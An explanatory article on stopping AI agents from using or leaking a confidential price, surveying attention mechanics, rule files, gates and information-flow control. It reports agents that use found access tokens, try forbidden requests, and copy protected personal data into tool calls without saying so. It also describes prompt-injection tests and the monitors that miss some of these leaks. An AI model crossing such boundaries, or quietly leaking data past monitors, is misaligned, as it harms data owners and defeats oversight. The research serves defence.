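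Deleting the settings file does not remove the password from older versions of the project or from other people's copies. Anthropic notes that Claude Code also keeps the five most recent backups of its configuration files. Apiiro therefore advises developers to change every exposed password before cleaning up, which makes the remaining copies useless. The pricing firm can make old copies of its floor price useless only by changing what it charges.

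## What an instruction to ignore information does once the model has it

The pricing firm may never find every copy of its minimum price, so it could instead add a line to the project's instruction file, such as "Ignore the firm's minimum price when you draft quotations." Unlike a path rule, this instruction applies wherever the price appears. But the harness does not enforce it. The harness sends the price and the instruction to the model together, and the model computes its answer from both.

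### Why the price stays in the computation

A model processes its context in layers. Within a layer, each token collects information from the tokens before it, in a step called attention. The model scores every visible token for its relevance to the current one and converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

weight of token *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

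Here *s*ⱼ is the score of token *j*, and *n* is the number of tokens. *KeyDiff* (2025) gives the score as the sum of two terms. The first measures how well a vector from the current token matches a vector from token *j*. The second is a mask, which in standard attention is zero if the current token may use token *j* and minus infinity if it may not.

The exponential of any finite number is above zero, so every visible token gets a weight above zero. Only a mask of minus infinity brings the weight to exactly zero. Suppose the context had just three tokens, with these scores:

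| Token | Score | Weight | Weight if the price is masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| quotation | 5 | 88.0% | 88.1% |
| Brandt | 3 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 4,150 | −2 | 0.08% | 0 |

An instruction to ignore the price adds tokens to the context. It may lower the price's attention score for later tokens, but no finite score produces a weight of zero. If the instruction comes after the price, it also cannot change how the model processed the price, because the model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it.

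Attention weights get very small in a long context. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) derives upper and lower limits for them when the scores stay within a fixed range. With a range of 10 and 100,000 tokens, the lower limit is about one part in 2.2 billion. A computer may round a small enough weight down to zero, but the user can't control when that happens. Some researchers replace softmax with entmax, a function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) contrasts this with softmax, which "always leaks". Even with entmax, the model's scores determine which tokens drop out, so a user's instruction to ignore a token doesn't guarantee that its weight will be zero.

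A token can have a large attention weight and almost no effect on the answer. The model multiplies each weight by a further vector from the token, and if that vector is close to zero, so is the contribution. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that because the weights have to add up to one, the model must put them somewhere even when there is nothing useful to collect.

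Even deleting the price is not enough if the provider keeps using the values it stored for the text after it. *KVEraser* (2026) calls these values "contaminated" because the model calculated them when the deleted passage was still in its context. *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026) warns that they can still encode that passage.

### A rules file and a gate

Many software teams treat an instruction file as a security control. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a 278-word rules file on four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The agents worked on small programs with the file, without it, and with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri switched off the agents' permission prompts to measure the file's effect alone.

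All the agents except Gemini CLI also faced four temptations:

- A service refused a request, but an older route marked "do not use" would have completed the job.
- The agent's access token did not work, and a more powerful one was lying in a nearby file, along with instructions for a destructive shortcut.
- Some text in the project or from the service told the agent to send its token to another address.
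- A file recommended a software package that Dhuri had invented.

For the first three, Dhuri placed a gate between the agent and the service. The gate was an ordinary program, with no language model, that blocked and logged forbidden requests. Behind the gate, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps (3 of the 45 without the rules file and 2 of the 45 with it). OpenCode made all five attempts, and the gate blocked them all.

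Five attempts are too few to show whether the rules file made a difference. Dhuri had also planned to run the agents without the gate, but a script error left the gate on at these three boundaries in every run with the rules file or with no file. The study therefore cannot show how often the rules file alone would have prevented a crossing. The gate was absent only in runs with the neutral file, where forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. The fourth boundary had no gate, and no agent added the invented package in 30 runs, with or without the rules file.

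One result hints that the file did influence behaviour. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project. In the five runs with it, no such token reached the service, although the gate blocked one attempt.

The file's clearest effect was to lower Codex's score on Dhuri's hidden tests from 99.0 to 67.7 per cent. One line required operations that might run twice, such as payments, to check a key supplied by the caller, but another required the agent to do exactly what the task specified. Codex added the key to operations whose tasks had not mentioned it. The other three agents applied the same lines differently, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex's choice was defensible, because the file also called for the strictest interpretation when in doubt.

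Dhuri tested agents' actions more than their reading. A gate like this one could stop the pricing firm's agent from sending a forbidden request, but not from basing a quotation on a price it had already read. The gate also covers only the boundaries that someone listed in advance.

### Forbidden tools that remain visible

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how often models choose a tool that their instructions forbid. Each of 200 tasks gave the model a reason to choose a forbidden tool. In one, a user claiming to be the chief financial officer told a data analysis agent to override the access controls and refund 5,000 dollars. The model had to choose one tool from the 71 to 182 it was shown.

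Uppala ran the tasks with no guidance, then with a list of the permitted tools and a ban on all others, and finally with the forbidden tools removed from the context. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | Size | Released | No guidance | Instruction | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | about 7 billion parameters | September 2024 | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
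| Llama 3.1 8B | about 8 billion parameters | July 2024 | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not published | October 2025 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The last column follows from the design, because the models could only choose from the tools they saw. Similarly, when a deny rule names a whole tool, Claude Code removes that tool from the context.

The other columns are weaker evidence about the strongest current agents, because two of the models are small and date from 2024, and Haiku is the small model in Anthropic's range. The models also could not decline a request. In a separate test, Uppala allowed them to answer without a tool and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could fulfil. With the instruction in place, Haiku made no tool call in 99 per cent of cases, against 35 per cent for Qwen and 13 per cent for Llama. A firm that allows its agent to refuse may therefore see fewer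 violations than the table shows, at least with a model like Haiku.

### Permitted data in the wrong place

An agent may need to read a fact for one purpose but not be allowed to send it elsewhere. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave five models an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation and asked them to prepare a product offer that did not need these details. In most sessions, a memo in the context said the details were required. The strongest version of the memo cited the authority of a compliance manager.

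The researchers varied the pressure from the memo and the strictness of the privacy instruction. In 90 of the 120 sessions, the instruction restricted the use of personal data. The models still copied at least one protected detail into the tool's arguments in 40 of them. Wording made a difference:

| Privacy instruction | Sessions with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 of 30 |
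| Do not send these four details without authorisation | 14 of 30 |
| Do not send them for this purpose or to this destination, whatever a memo says | 8 of 30 |

Under the strictest instruction, the two DeepSeek V4 models leaked nothing in six sessions each. The three Claude models, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, leaked in 8 of 18 sessions combined. Six sessions per model are too few to rank individual models. The count for Haiku may be too low, because the researchers could not extract a tool call from 10 of its 24 responses and did not count those as leaks.

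In sessions with a leak, the model copied 3.25 of the four details on average. A monitor that read only the model's prose would have missed many of these cases, since the DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions without writing that they were making an exception. Dong and colleagues captured the tool calls before they ran, so no data was sent.

One proposed safeguard is a program that checks the arguments of each tool call against the permitted purpose and destination. In a small trial on prepared calls, it blocked all 21 forbidden calls and allowed the three permitted ones. It recognises only exact values and conversions that someone has registered beforehand, so it would probably miss a paraphrase of the floor price.

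### Staying silent about a fact and using it

An agent that never mentions the floor price may still let it affect the quotation. Detecting this requires the test used in the influence reading, which is to remove or change the price, keep everything else the same, and check whether the quotation changes. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines influence so that a fact has none if it merely supports an answer the model would have given anyway.

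Asking a model which words affect its output is a poor substitute for removing them and checking what changes. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes words whose removal changes what a model writes, even though the same model, when asked, answers that they make no difference.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The secret word appeared in none of the stories. A second model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that belonged to a given word. For five of the seven story-writing models, the second model picked correctly in 64 to 79 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had the secret "lighthouse" and wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase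 to polish a great lens.

The researchers also paired stories written with a secret and stories written without one. For Opus 4.6, the reader identified the story written with the secret in 80 per cent of pairs, so the secret had changed the writing even though the model had not revealed it.

A stricter instruction, to avoid every theme or image associated with the word, pushed most models towards the word's opposite. With the secret "patience", Opus wrote about a man hurling a plate at a wall and speeding away in his car. The reader picked the right story for Opus only 25 per cent of the time, so anyone who reversed the guess would be right 75 per cent of the time. An agent told to avoid the floor price could make a similar mistake by quoting suspiciously far above it.

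*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that when models refused to reveal a secret number, the number still affected their answers to unrelated requests. Whether those answers gave the number away depended partly on the form of the text. Short jokes revealed nothing, because the models told much the same few jokes whatever the secret. Five-paragraph essays gave away the secret for only one of the five models tested. A price quotation also has a fixed form, but a secret number could affect the price in it.

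In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) measured a much weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They asked it to describe a scene, such as an arctic landscape, and in some runs told it not to mention a particular thing, such as a white bear. The model never mentioned the thing when told not to, but did in 10 per cent of runs where the prompt left it out altogether. The descriptions written under the instruction were still closer in meaning to the forbidden thing than those from runs where the prompt left it out, by a statistically detectable but small margin (0.23 standard deviations).

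In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested whether models playing game characters would reveal facts their characters could not know. Each model's input included something its character could not hear or understand, marked as such, and another character then asked about it. The scenes came in pairs that differed only in the hidden fact. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang subtracted the share of replies that named the other scene's fact. After this correction, the rate at which 11 open-weight models used the hidden fact was 67 percentage points for speech in an unknown language and 72 points for speech out of earshot. Most of the models could correctly identify what the character had perceived.

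Zhang also tested whether models use a hidden fact without repeating it. Four of the models had to choose which of two places the character would search. Changing only the hidden fact shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points, although the character could not have known it. When Zhang replaced the hidden event with what the character could observe, the average rate of use across four kinds of hidden event fell from 60.7 points to zero, and the models used permitted facts as often as before.

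Dong and colleagues looked for hidden influence and did not find it. They gave two DeepSeek models incomes of 75,000, 175,000 or 275,000 dollars, told them not to use this information, and checked which product tier they offered. The models offered the standard tier in all 60 calls. When the instructions permitted a link between income and tier, the models followed it in all 30 calls, so the test could have detected an influence. The free text differed in nearly every call, but it differed just as much when the income stayed the same. The pricing firm would likewise have to run its agent several times with each floor price to learn how much the quotations vary when the floor price stays the same.

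### Withdrawing a fact after the model has used it

Suppose the agent has proposed 4,300 euros, and the salesperson then says, "Forget the minimum price I gave you." If the cost of the work justifies 4,300 on its own, the proposal should stay the same, because an agent that had never seen the minimum would also propose 4,300.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested how ten open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters respond when information is withdrawn. In the simplest task, the model had to select the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. After the model answered, the researchers withdrew the priority and asked again. The models answered correctly 93.1 per cent of the time when the selection should have changed, but only 46.7 per cent of the time when the candidate who lost priority also had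 the highest score and should still have been selected. Many models dropped a correct answer when the original reason for it was withdrawn.

Letting the models write out a brief reason raised the 46.7 per cent figure to 74.5 per cent. Telling them to review the remaining evidence helped less, adding an average of 3.2 points across four kinds of task. Training on examples of a task added between 31 and 53 points on that task but carried over poorly to others. The models had learned to react when a fact was withdrawn, but they did not reliably work out what would follow if it had never been there.

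*Unable to Forget* (2025) describes a test in which models read a long series of updates to the same items and had to recall the latest values. Telling the models to forget all previous updates improved their accuracy only marginally.

Models also have trouble setting aside what they learned in training. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to forecast events using only knowledge from before 2023, although their training covered the outcomes. The instruction closed 48 per cent of the gap between the models' accuracy on these events and their accuracy on events they could not have known about. In the models trained for reasoning, 98.8 per cent of the written reasoning contained no forbidden knowledge, yet the forecasts benefited from it. These percentages may not apply to a price in the context, but the result gives reason not to rely on an agent's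 written reasoning as evidence that it ignored something.

### What prose can do that a path rule cannot

The strongest current models follow such instructions far more often than these averages suggest. In Zhang's main test, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 used hidden speech at a rate of at most 1 point, and Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points in one version, but only 3 when Zhang let it reason for longer. All five models still used the facts they were allowed to use. An instruction may therefore be enough for a firm that can tolerate occasional failures.

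This compliance can depend on details unrelated to the rule. When Zhang changed the input layout, character description, general instructions and question all at once, the rate rose from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Sonnet 5.5. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point.

A more capable model may also be better at avoiding mention of a fact but no less influenced by it. Holtzman and West found no sign of the secret in stories by Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but their reader identified it 84 per cent of the time in stories by the 70-billion-parameter version. They suggest that larger models attend more to their instructions and write more varied stories, which gives the secret more choices to affect. They did not test the models that did best in Zhang's experiment.

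Written instructions can also make distinctions that a path rule cannot. The firm could write, "Use the minimum price to check a finished quotation. Do not use it to choose the opening price, and do not mention it to the customer." A deny rule can only allow or block reading the file, so it cannot permit one use of the price and forbid the others. Roy's rule about the compiler also depended on the purpose of a read.

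The firm can enforce part of this instruction with ordinary software that blocks any outgoing message containing the minimum price. The ban on using the minimum to choose the opening price is harder to check, because a quotation for 4,300 euros looks the same whether the agent based it on the cost of the work or on the minimum.

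## Labelling data and carrying the label through a model call

To know whether a quotation depends on the floor price, the firm would have to track the price from the start. It would label the pricing file as restricted, and the harness would apply the same label to everything that it or the model made from the file. The harness would then check the label on each message before it left the firm, however the message was worded.

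Labelling data and carrying the labels through a computation is called information-flow control, and most of its theory is decades older than language models. It is harder to apply to a model call because nobody can directly see which parts of the context an answer depends on.

### Combining labels

Denning worked out in 1976 that a set of labels needs a rule for which label may flow into which. Information may always stay at its own label, and if A may flow into B and B into C, then A may flow into C. Any two labels also need a join, the least restrictive label that both may flow into. A finite set of labels with these properties and a lowest label, such as "public", forms a lattice.

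The firm could use sets of departments as labels, with the empty set for public information:

```
pricing.md: {finance}        salaries.md: {personnel}
a margin calculated from both files: {finance, personnel}
```

The join here is the union of the two sets. The margin may go into a file labelled {finance, personnel}, but not into one labelled {finance} or a public one.

A result has to be at least as restricted as each of its inputs. Otherwise, as Denning showed, a program allowed to store *a* + *b* somewhere but not *a* could set *b* to zero and store *a* there anyway.

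Labels can record trust in the same way, and combining trusted text with untrusted text gives an untrusted result. Much of the recent work on agents uses trust labels to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. The mathematics is the same for trust and secrecy, but a test of one does not measure the other, and several of the tests below are about trust.

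### Explicit and implicit flows

An explicit flow copies or transforms the data itself:

```
floor = read("secrets/pricing.md")
opening_price = floor + 150
```

The program calculates the opening price of 4,300 euros from the floor, so the price gets the floor's label. Taint tracking handles this case well because the tracker can label the result of an operation on labelled data.

An implicit flow comes from a decision that depends on the data:

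```
too_low = false
if quotation < floor then too_low = true
```

The program never copies the floor into `too_low`, but anyone who reads `too_low` learns whether the floor is higher than the quotation. Denning pointed out that the information flows even when the program skips the second assignment. If `too_low` is still false at the end, the reader knows that the floor is no higher than the quotation.

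A tracker can give every value written inside a branch the label of the branch's condition, an idea Denning credits to Fenton. This does not cover a branch the program never enters, because nothing is written there to label. Garby, Gordon and Sands (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026) found this gap in CaMeL, an agent design that otherwise tracks labels through the code its model writes. One remedy is to analyse the program before it runs, when both branches are visible. Another is to halt the program whenever code under a restricted condition tries to change an unrestricted variable.

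Neither remedy works inside a language model, because it has no written branches to inspect. If an agent asks the manager for approval because its quotation is below the floor, it has used the floor to make a decision, even if its request contains nothing from the pricing file.

### Noninterference and declassification

All this tracking aims at noninterference, the formal version of the influence reading, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. For a customer who sees only the quotation, it requires this:

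```
floor = 4,150   →   the customer sees "Your quotation is 4,300 euros"
floor = 3,600   →   the customer sees "Your quotation is 4,300 euros"
```

The property covers both explicit and implicit flows because it compares results, regardless of how the information travelled. An earlier paper, *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977), described a check that could prove that a program's supposedly nonconfidential results do not depend on confidential input. The check was simple enough to build into most compilers of the time.

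The firm's yes-or-no script breaks noninterference, so the firm can use it only with declassification, a deliberate and authorised lowering of the label:

```
acceptable = (quotation >= floor)      label: {finance}
declassify(acceptable)                 label: public
```

The second line is an exception to the guarantee, but it is written in one place where someone can review it. The corresponding step for trust is called endorsement. Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts an untrusted email into one of a few fixed categories and then treats the category as trusted. With *n* categories, whoever wrote the email can pass on at most log₂ *n* bits. The yes-or-no script releases one bit per question.

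### The join rule for a model call

Because a tracker cannot follow data through the model, the conservative rule assumes that the output depends on all of it:

label of the output = label of item 1 ⊔ label of item 2 ⊔ … ⊔ label of item *n*

The symbol ⊔ stands for the join, and the items are everything in the context. If any item is restricted, so is the output.

This rule works because a model computes its output from the context and some randomness. If the output's label is public, then every item in the context was public, so the context contained neither the pricing file nor anything made from it. A different floor price would have produced the same context, and the probability of each possible answer would have been the same. This holds whether or not the model follows instructions, and however much attention it pays to any item.

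Paraphrasing restricted text does not remove the label either. If a restricted conversation is compacted, the summary is the output of a model call, so it inherits the label even if it mentions no figure or file. The same is true of a memory note or a subagent's report, if the harness stores the label with the text.

This approach depends on every item having a correct label, including system reminders, tool descriptions and search results. Labels must also account for how items were chosen. If a search returns a public document because of something in the pricing file, the result has to carry the file's label.

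When an item has no label, the harness has to assign a default. If the default is "public", the manager's email is labelled public, and so is an answer that repeats 4,150. The record would show no fault, because the harness applied the rule correctly to a wrong label. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) recommends giving unlabelled documents the most restrictive label instead. That is safe, but a single unlabelled email then restricts the whole answer.

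No default helps if someone has labelled the email wrongly, for example as ordinary sales correspondence because of the folder it is in. Siddiqui and colleagues assume that input labels are given and correct, and note that some systems already supply them, such as mail servers that mark external messages and office software that classifies documents. Those labels describe where a document came from or how its owner classified it, and the person who repeated the price in an email may not have classified that email at all.

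### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues built the join rule into a small programming language for agents, called LLMbda, and proved that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference. LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language that theorists use to reason about programs, with operations on a conversation. A program can send a message, receive a reply, clear the conversation or fork it (make a temporary copy). Every value has a label, and the conversation's label is the join of the labels of all messages sent in it.

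The pricing firm's agent might run like this:

1. The program sends the salesperson's request. The conversation is public.
2. It sends the text of the pricing file, and the conversation becomes restricted.
3. It receives a reply. The reply is restricted, whatever it contains. If the reply is code, the program runs it, and everything the code computes is restricted too.
4. It sends a second question about delivery dates. The answer is also restricted, because the pricing file is still in the conversation.

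The program could have done steps 2 and 3 in a fork. The main conversation would then be unchanged and still labelled public, and the restricted reply would exist only as a value that the program holds. The program can store that value or compare it with something, but if it sends the value to the model, the main conversation becomes restricted.

LLMbda also blocks implicit flows into the conversation. In one example, a program asks the model to remember that *x* is false, then sends "Set x = true" only if a secret value is true. The interpreter that runs LLMbda code stops at that message. Sending it would reveal the secret to anyone who later asked the model for *x*. In a run where the secret is false, the program doesn't send the message and the conversation stays public.

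Stopping a run weakens the guarantee, because an observer may notice that it ended early. The theorem is therefore termination-insensitive: the restricted data may affect whether the program finishes, but not what a finished program shows. For a model that answers at random, Garby and colleagues compare the probabilities of all visible results under two different values of the restricted data. They require that some single set of probabilities, adding up to no more than one, be at least as large as both for every result. The statistical distance between the two sets of results is then at most the average of their chances of not finishing. If 2 per cent of runs fail to finish with one floor price and 4 per cent with another, that distance is at most 3 percentage points.

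One such leak may not matter, but a program that someone can rerun at will may leak one bit on each run. Garby and colleagues found this problem in CaMeL too, where an untracked loop restarts the program after a refusal. In LLMbda, the loop has to be part of the tracked program.

Garby and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and the same Lean code runs the agents. The guarantee holds even if the model obeys an attacker completely, because the theorem assumes nothing about the content of a reply. It does assume that the reply depends only on the conversation the program sent. A provider that added its own stored notes about the user would break this assumption. The theorem also does not cover differences in response time, such as those caused by a shared prompt cache.

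To see whether such an agent could do useful work, Garby and colleagues wrote one called Randori and tested it on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attacks in the data an agent reads. Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with the model GPT-5.2 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 18 with its policy checks on and 32 with them off. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. There were only 16 different tasks, so the completion rates are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

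Randori has two features that reduce the practical drawbacks of labels. When a program fails after reading untrusted data, the error message is untrusted too, and so is any corrected program that the model writes in response. Randori avoids this by rehearsing on artificial data until the program works, and only then running it on the real data. It also lets the model write endorsements into its program before it has seen any outside data. When the researchers removed that option, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. The benchmark measures protection against injected instructions and does not test whether a floor price stays secret.

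### Over-tainting

The join rule restricts an answer if even one item in the context is restricted. If each of *n* items is restricted with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance that the answer is restricted is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 2 per cent of items restricted, the chance rises quickly:

| Items in the context | Chance that the answer is restricted |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
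| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

An agent can easily collect 50 items in an afternoon, including files, emails, search results and notes. Since text usually stays in the context, the label stays raised until someone clears the conversation. Notes saved from a restricted session are also restricted, so the next session may start out restricted. The research literature calls this spread of labels to harmless data over-tainting or label creep.

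Restricted files tend to turn up together in the sessions of people who work with them, so the formula, which treats items as independent, underestimates how many sessions stay clean. Missing labels reduce that number if the harness treats unlabelled items as restricted. If a tenth of all items have no label, *p* rises from 2 to almost 12 per cent, and the chance that ten items include at least one treated as restricted rises from 18 to about 72 per cent.

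For the salesperson, over-tainting means the harness blocks an ordinary quotation to Brandt because the agent opened a restricted file two hours earlier. If she has to approve every message by hand, she will probably stop reading them, and the labels will protect very little.

A firm may object to a label for two reasons: the label is wrong because the answer was not based on the restricted item, or the label is right but the firm wants to send the answer anyway. Better tracking can correct only the first problem.

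In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined programs that fill a prompt template with values and send it to a model. Only 12 to 14 per cent of the values had no visible effect on the output, so the join rule was right about most of them. Developers had chosen what to put in these prompts. An agent that gathers its own material over many steps probably accumulates much more that it never uses.

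### Estimating which inputs mattered

Several methods try to drop the labels of inputs that did not affect the answer. A method can produce a missed flow, where it drops the label of an input that did affect the answer, or a false flow, where it keeps the label of an input that did not.

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed the first such method for language models, which removes the restricted sources and checks whether the answer still holds. Xu and colleagues' system, Sightline, examines the model's attention. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which searches an agent's log after the work is done.

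| Method | What it works from | Main test | Missed flows | False flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join rule | a correct label on every item | none needed | none | every unused input |
| Permissive analysis, Siddiqui and colleagues | labelled documents, the question and the answer | 3,465 questions about pairs of news articles | 23% of the labels it dropped | 43% of the labels it could have dropped |
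| Sightline, Xu and colleagues | the exact prompt and output, and an open model's attention | 4,918 pairs of input and output for each of four models | about 1% | 34 to 56% of unused inputs |
| NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues | the agent's full log and a list of sources and sensitive actions | 400 scripted scenarios | 13 of 200 | 16 of 200 |

The percentages are not directly comparable because each test used its own material and definition of a flow. Missing a flow also has a different effect in permissive analysis, where it makes the answer worse but does not leak the document.

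### Answering again without the restricted source

Permissive analysis does more than relabel an answer. Take a context with the pricing file, a public price list and Brandt's order, from which the agent has drafted a quotation:

1. The system removes every item above a chosen label, here the pricing file.
2. It calculates how probable the model would find the same draft without that file.
3. If the draft is nearly as probable as before, within a set tolerance, the system accepts the lower label. Otherwise the draft stays restricted.
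4. After accepting the lower label, the system discards the draft and has the model write a new one from the reduced context.

The fourth step preserves the guarantee because the new draft comes from a context that never contained the pricing file, so the floor price cannot have affected its wording or its figure. If the system wrongly decided in step 3 that the file was unimportant, even because an attacker manipulated the estimate, the quotation may be poor, but it contains nothing from the file.

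The decision to accept the lower label depends on the file, so it still leaks some information. An observer who receives a quotation learns that the floor made little difference to the first draft. LLMbda's theorem allows this kind of yes-or-no leak, which could add up over many requests.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with two sizes of Llama 2, a 2023 model family. In one test, each question came with 14 documents, and the method had to find every combination of documents that was enough to answer it. It found exactly the right combinations for 86 per cent of the questions. Asking the model which documents it had used gave the right combinations for 2 per cent with the smaller model and 13 per cent with the larger one. In a test with 40 short agent conversations, the method found a less restrictive label than this kind of baseline in more than 85 per cent of cases.

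News articles were harder. The table gives the smaller model's results when the system always retrieved the relevant articles. With an ordinary search, which sometimes missed them, the share of wrongly dropped labels rose from 23 to 30 per cent. The researchers mostly scored prepared reference answers rather than the model's own, which makes the task somewhat cleaner than in real use.

The method needs one extra scoring pass and one extra answer for two labels, but the number of passes can grow exponentially when there are many labels that cannot be ranked against each other.

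Copies are a problem for any method that removes one source at a time. If the pricing file and the manager's email both give the floor price, removing the file changes nothing, because the model still has the email. Permissive analysis would then drop the file's label, and the model would write the quotation from a context that still includes the floor price. This respects the labels, since the email was marked public. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that if a text occurs in several interchangeable copies, removing any one has no effect, even when the answer depends entirely on what they contain.

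### Reading the model's attention

Attribution methods try to identify which parts of the context an answer came from. Many are designed to supply citations, which is a slightly different task from labelling. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the evidence that supports a conclusion from whatever influenced it, and notes that a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. A label has to follow influence, so a method that finds good citations may miss a floor price that changed the quoted price without justifying it.

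Xu and colleagues analysed the signals that such methods rely on. Some of these signals measure how much a tiny change to an input would alter the output, and they shrink towards zero when the model is nearly certain of its answer. If a model is 99.9 per cent sure that a quotation is "too low", a tiny change in the floor hardly alters its output, although a much lower floor would reverse the answer.

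Attention is more closely tied to influence. In an ordinary transformer, the standard design of language models, a small change to one part of the context can affect later text only through attention to that part. A part that received no attention could therefore be ruled out as an influence, at least for small changes. But softmax, the function that sets attention weights, gives every visible token some attention. Xu and colleagues construct a case in which an input receives about two billionths of the attention, yet changing its value would still flip the answer. Strong attention to a part does not prove that the model used it either.

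Sightline therefore learns from examples which patterns of attention go with real use:

1. It runs an open model once over the recorded prompt and output.
2. For each input, it records how much attention the output pays to it in each of the model's attention heads, the units that compute attention separately.
3. A simple statistical model, trained on labelled examples, turns these numbers into a score.
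4. Sightline drops the label of any input whose score is below a threshold.

Xu and colleagues calibrated the threshold, aiming for a miss rate of 1 per cent. They drew one real flow at random from each of about 1,000 groups of related software projects and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. A new real flow from the same kind of software then has at most a 1 per cent chance of scoring below it.

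They tested this on calls from 2,103 groups of projects not used in training. Sightline removed 44 to 66 per cent of the false flows, depending on the model, compared with 22 to 38 per cent for the best existing method at the same target. Extra copies of a value caused serious problems for the method of removing one source, but almost none for Sightline. A reading takes less than about a fifth of a second, and an open model can read calls made to a closed one about as accurately as it reads its own.

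The reference answers came from three language models, which read each prompt and output and decided by majority vote whether the output used a given value. Most of the values were also reconstructions, because the researchers could not run all the programs with real users. In a separate check, Sightline found all 476 planted values, which appeared word for word in the output.

Xu and colleagues also replayed attacks on an agent from AgentDojo. With a target miss rate of 5 per cent, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a rule against risky actions on untrusted data still stopped all 34 of the attackers' tool calls. The result is promising, but it comes from one setting, a sample of 120 steps by an agent with a small model.

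### Searching the log afterwards

NeuroTaint works from the agent's log and needs no access to the model's internals. The log has to include the prompts, tool calls and their results, memory operations and the model's written reasoning. Someone also lists the sources to follow, such as a web search, and the sensitive actions, such as sending an email. Cai and colleagues built it to trace untrusted text, but the pricing file could also be listed as a source.

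NeuroTaint first links each action to the sources that came before it, including sources from earlier sessions that reached the agent through memory. It then looks for evidence that the content got through, starting with the cheapest test:

1. When a source returns text, NeuroTaint adds a unique marker to it, and later looks for the marker in the action.
2. It looks for stretches of shared wording.
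3. It compares the meaning of the two texts with a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers.
4. It repeats that comparison with small pieces of the source, in case only one paragraph of a long document matters.
5. If it finds nothing, it shows a language model the history with the source replaced by neutral text, and asks whether the agent would still have taken the same action.

The last stage is meant to detect influence that leaves no trace in the text. It relies on a model to estimate what the agent would have done and to rate its own confidence in that estimate, without rerunning the agent.

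Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, with a real flow in half of them. Its performance depended on how the content travelled:

| How the source reached the action | Scenarios | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text, wholly or in part, or a fragment of a long document | 75 | 0 |
| Paraphrase, including paraphrase by way of memory or another agent | 85 | 10 |
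| Influence on the decision, without visible content | 40 | 3 |

Fides, an agent design that tracks labels and source-to-action paths, missed 92 flows in the same test and raised 106 false alarms. Forty of the misses were in four frameworks where it raised no alarms, which suggests a problem with the set-up more than with labels.

Most of NeuroTaint's 16 false alarms involved an action on the same topic as the source or a fact that the model could have produced without the source. That would be a problem for the pricing firm, because every quotation is on the same topic as the price file.

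The test also fixed in advance whether a flow should occur in each scenario, regardless of what the agent did. Most results come from GPT-4.1 mini, an older and weaker model on which the attacks often succeeded. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's detection rate dropped from 94 to 55 per cent. Part of that drop occurred because Opus refused some of the attacks, which left nothing to detect, but the test doesn't measure how large that part is.

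NeuroTaint runs after the agent has acted, so it would not have stopped Tuesday's email to Brandt. The firm could use it on Friday to find out that the email contained the floor price, and then change its settings or its price.

### What a small miss rate adds up to

The formula for over-tainting also applies to missed flows. If a method misses 1 per cent of real flows and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is about 39 per cent over 50 flows and 87 per cent over 200. A firm that handles 200 restricted flows a week would miss about two a week on average. That may be acceptable for planning figures, but probably not for passwords.

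The 1 per cent is also an average over calls like those used for calibration, so it does not cover a customer who tries different wordings until one gets through. The join rule does not have this weakness, because no wording can remove an item from the context.

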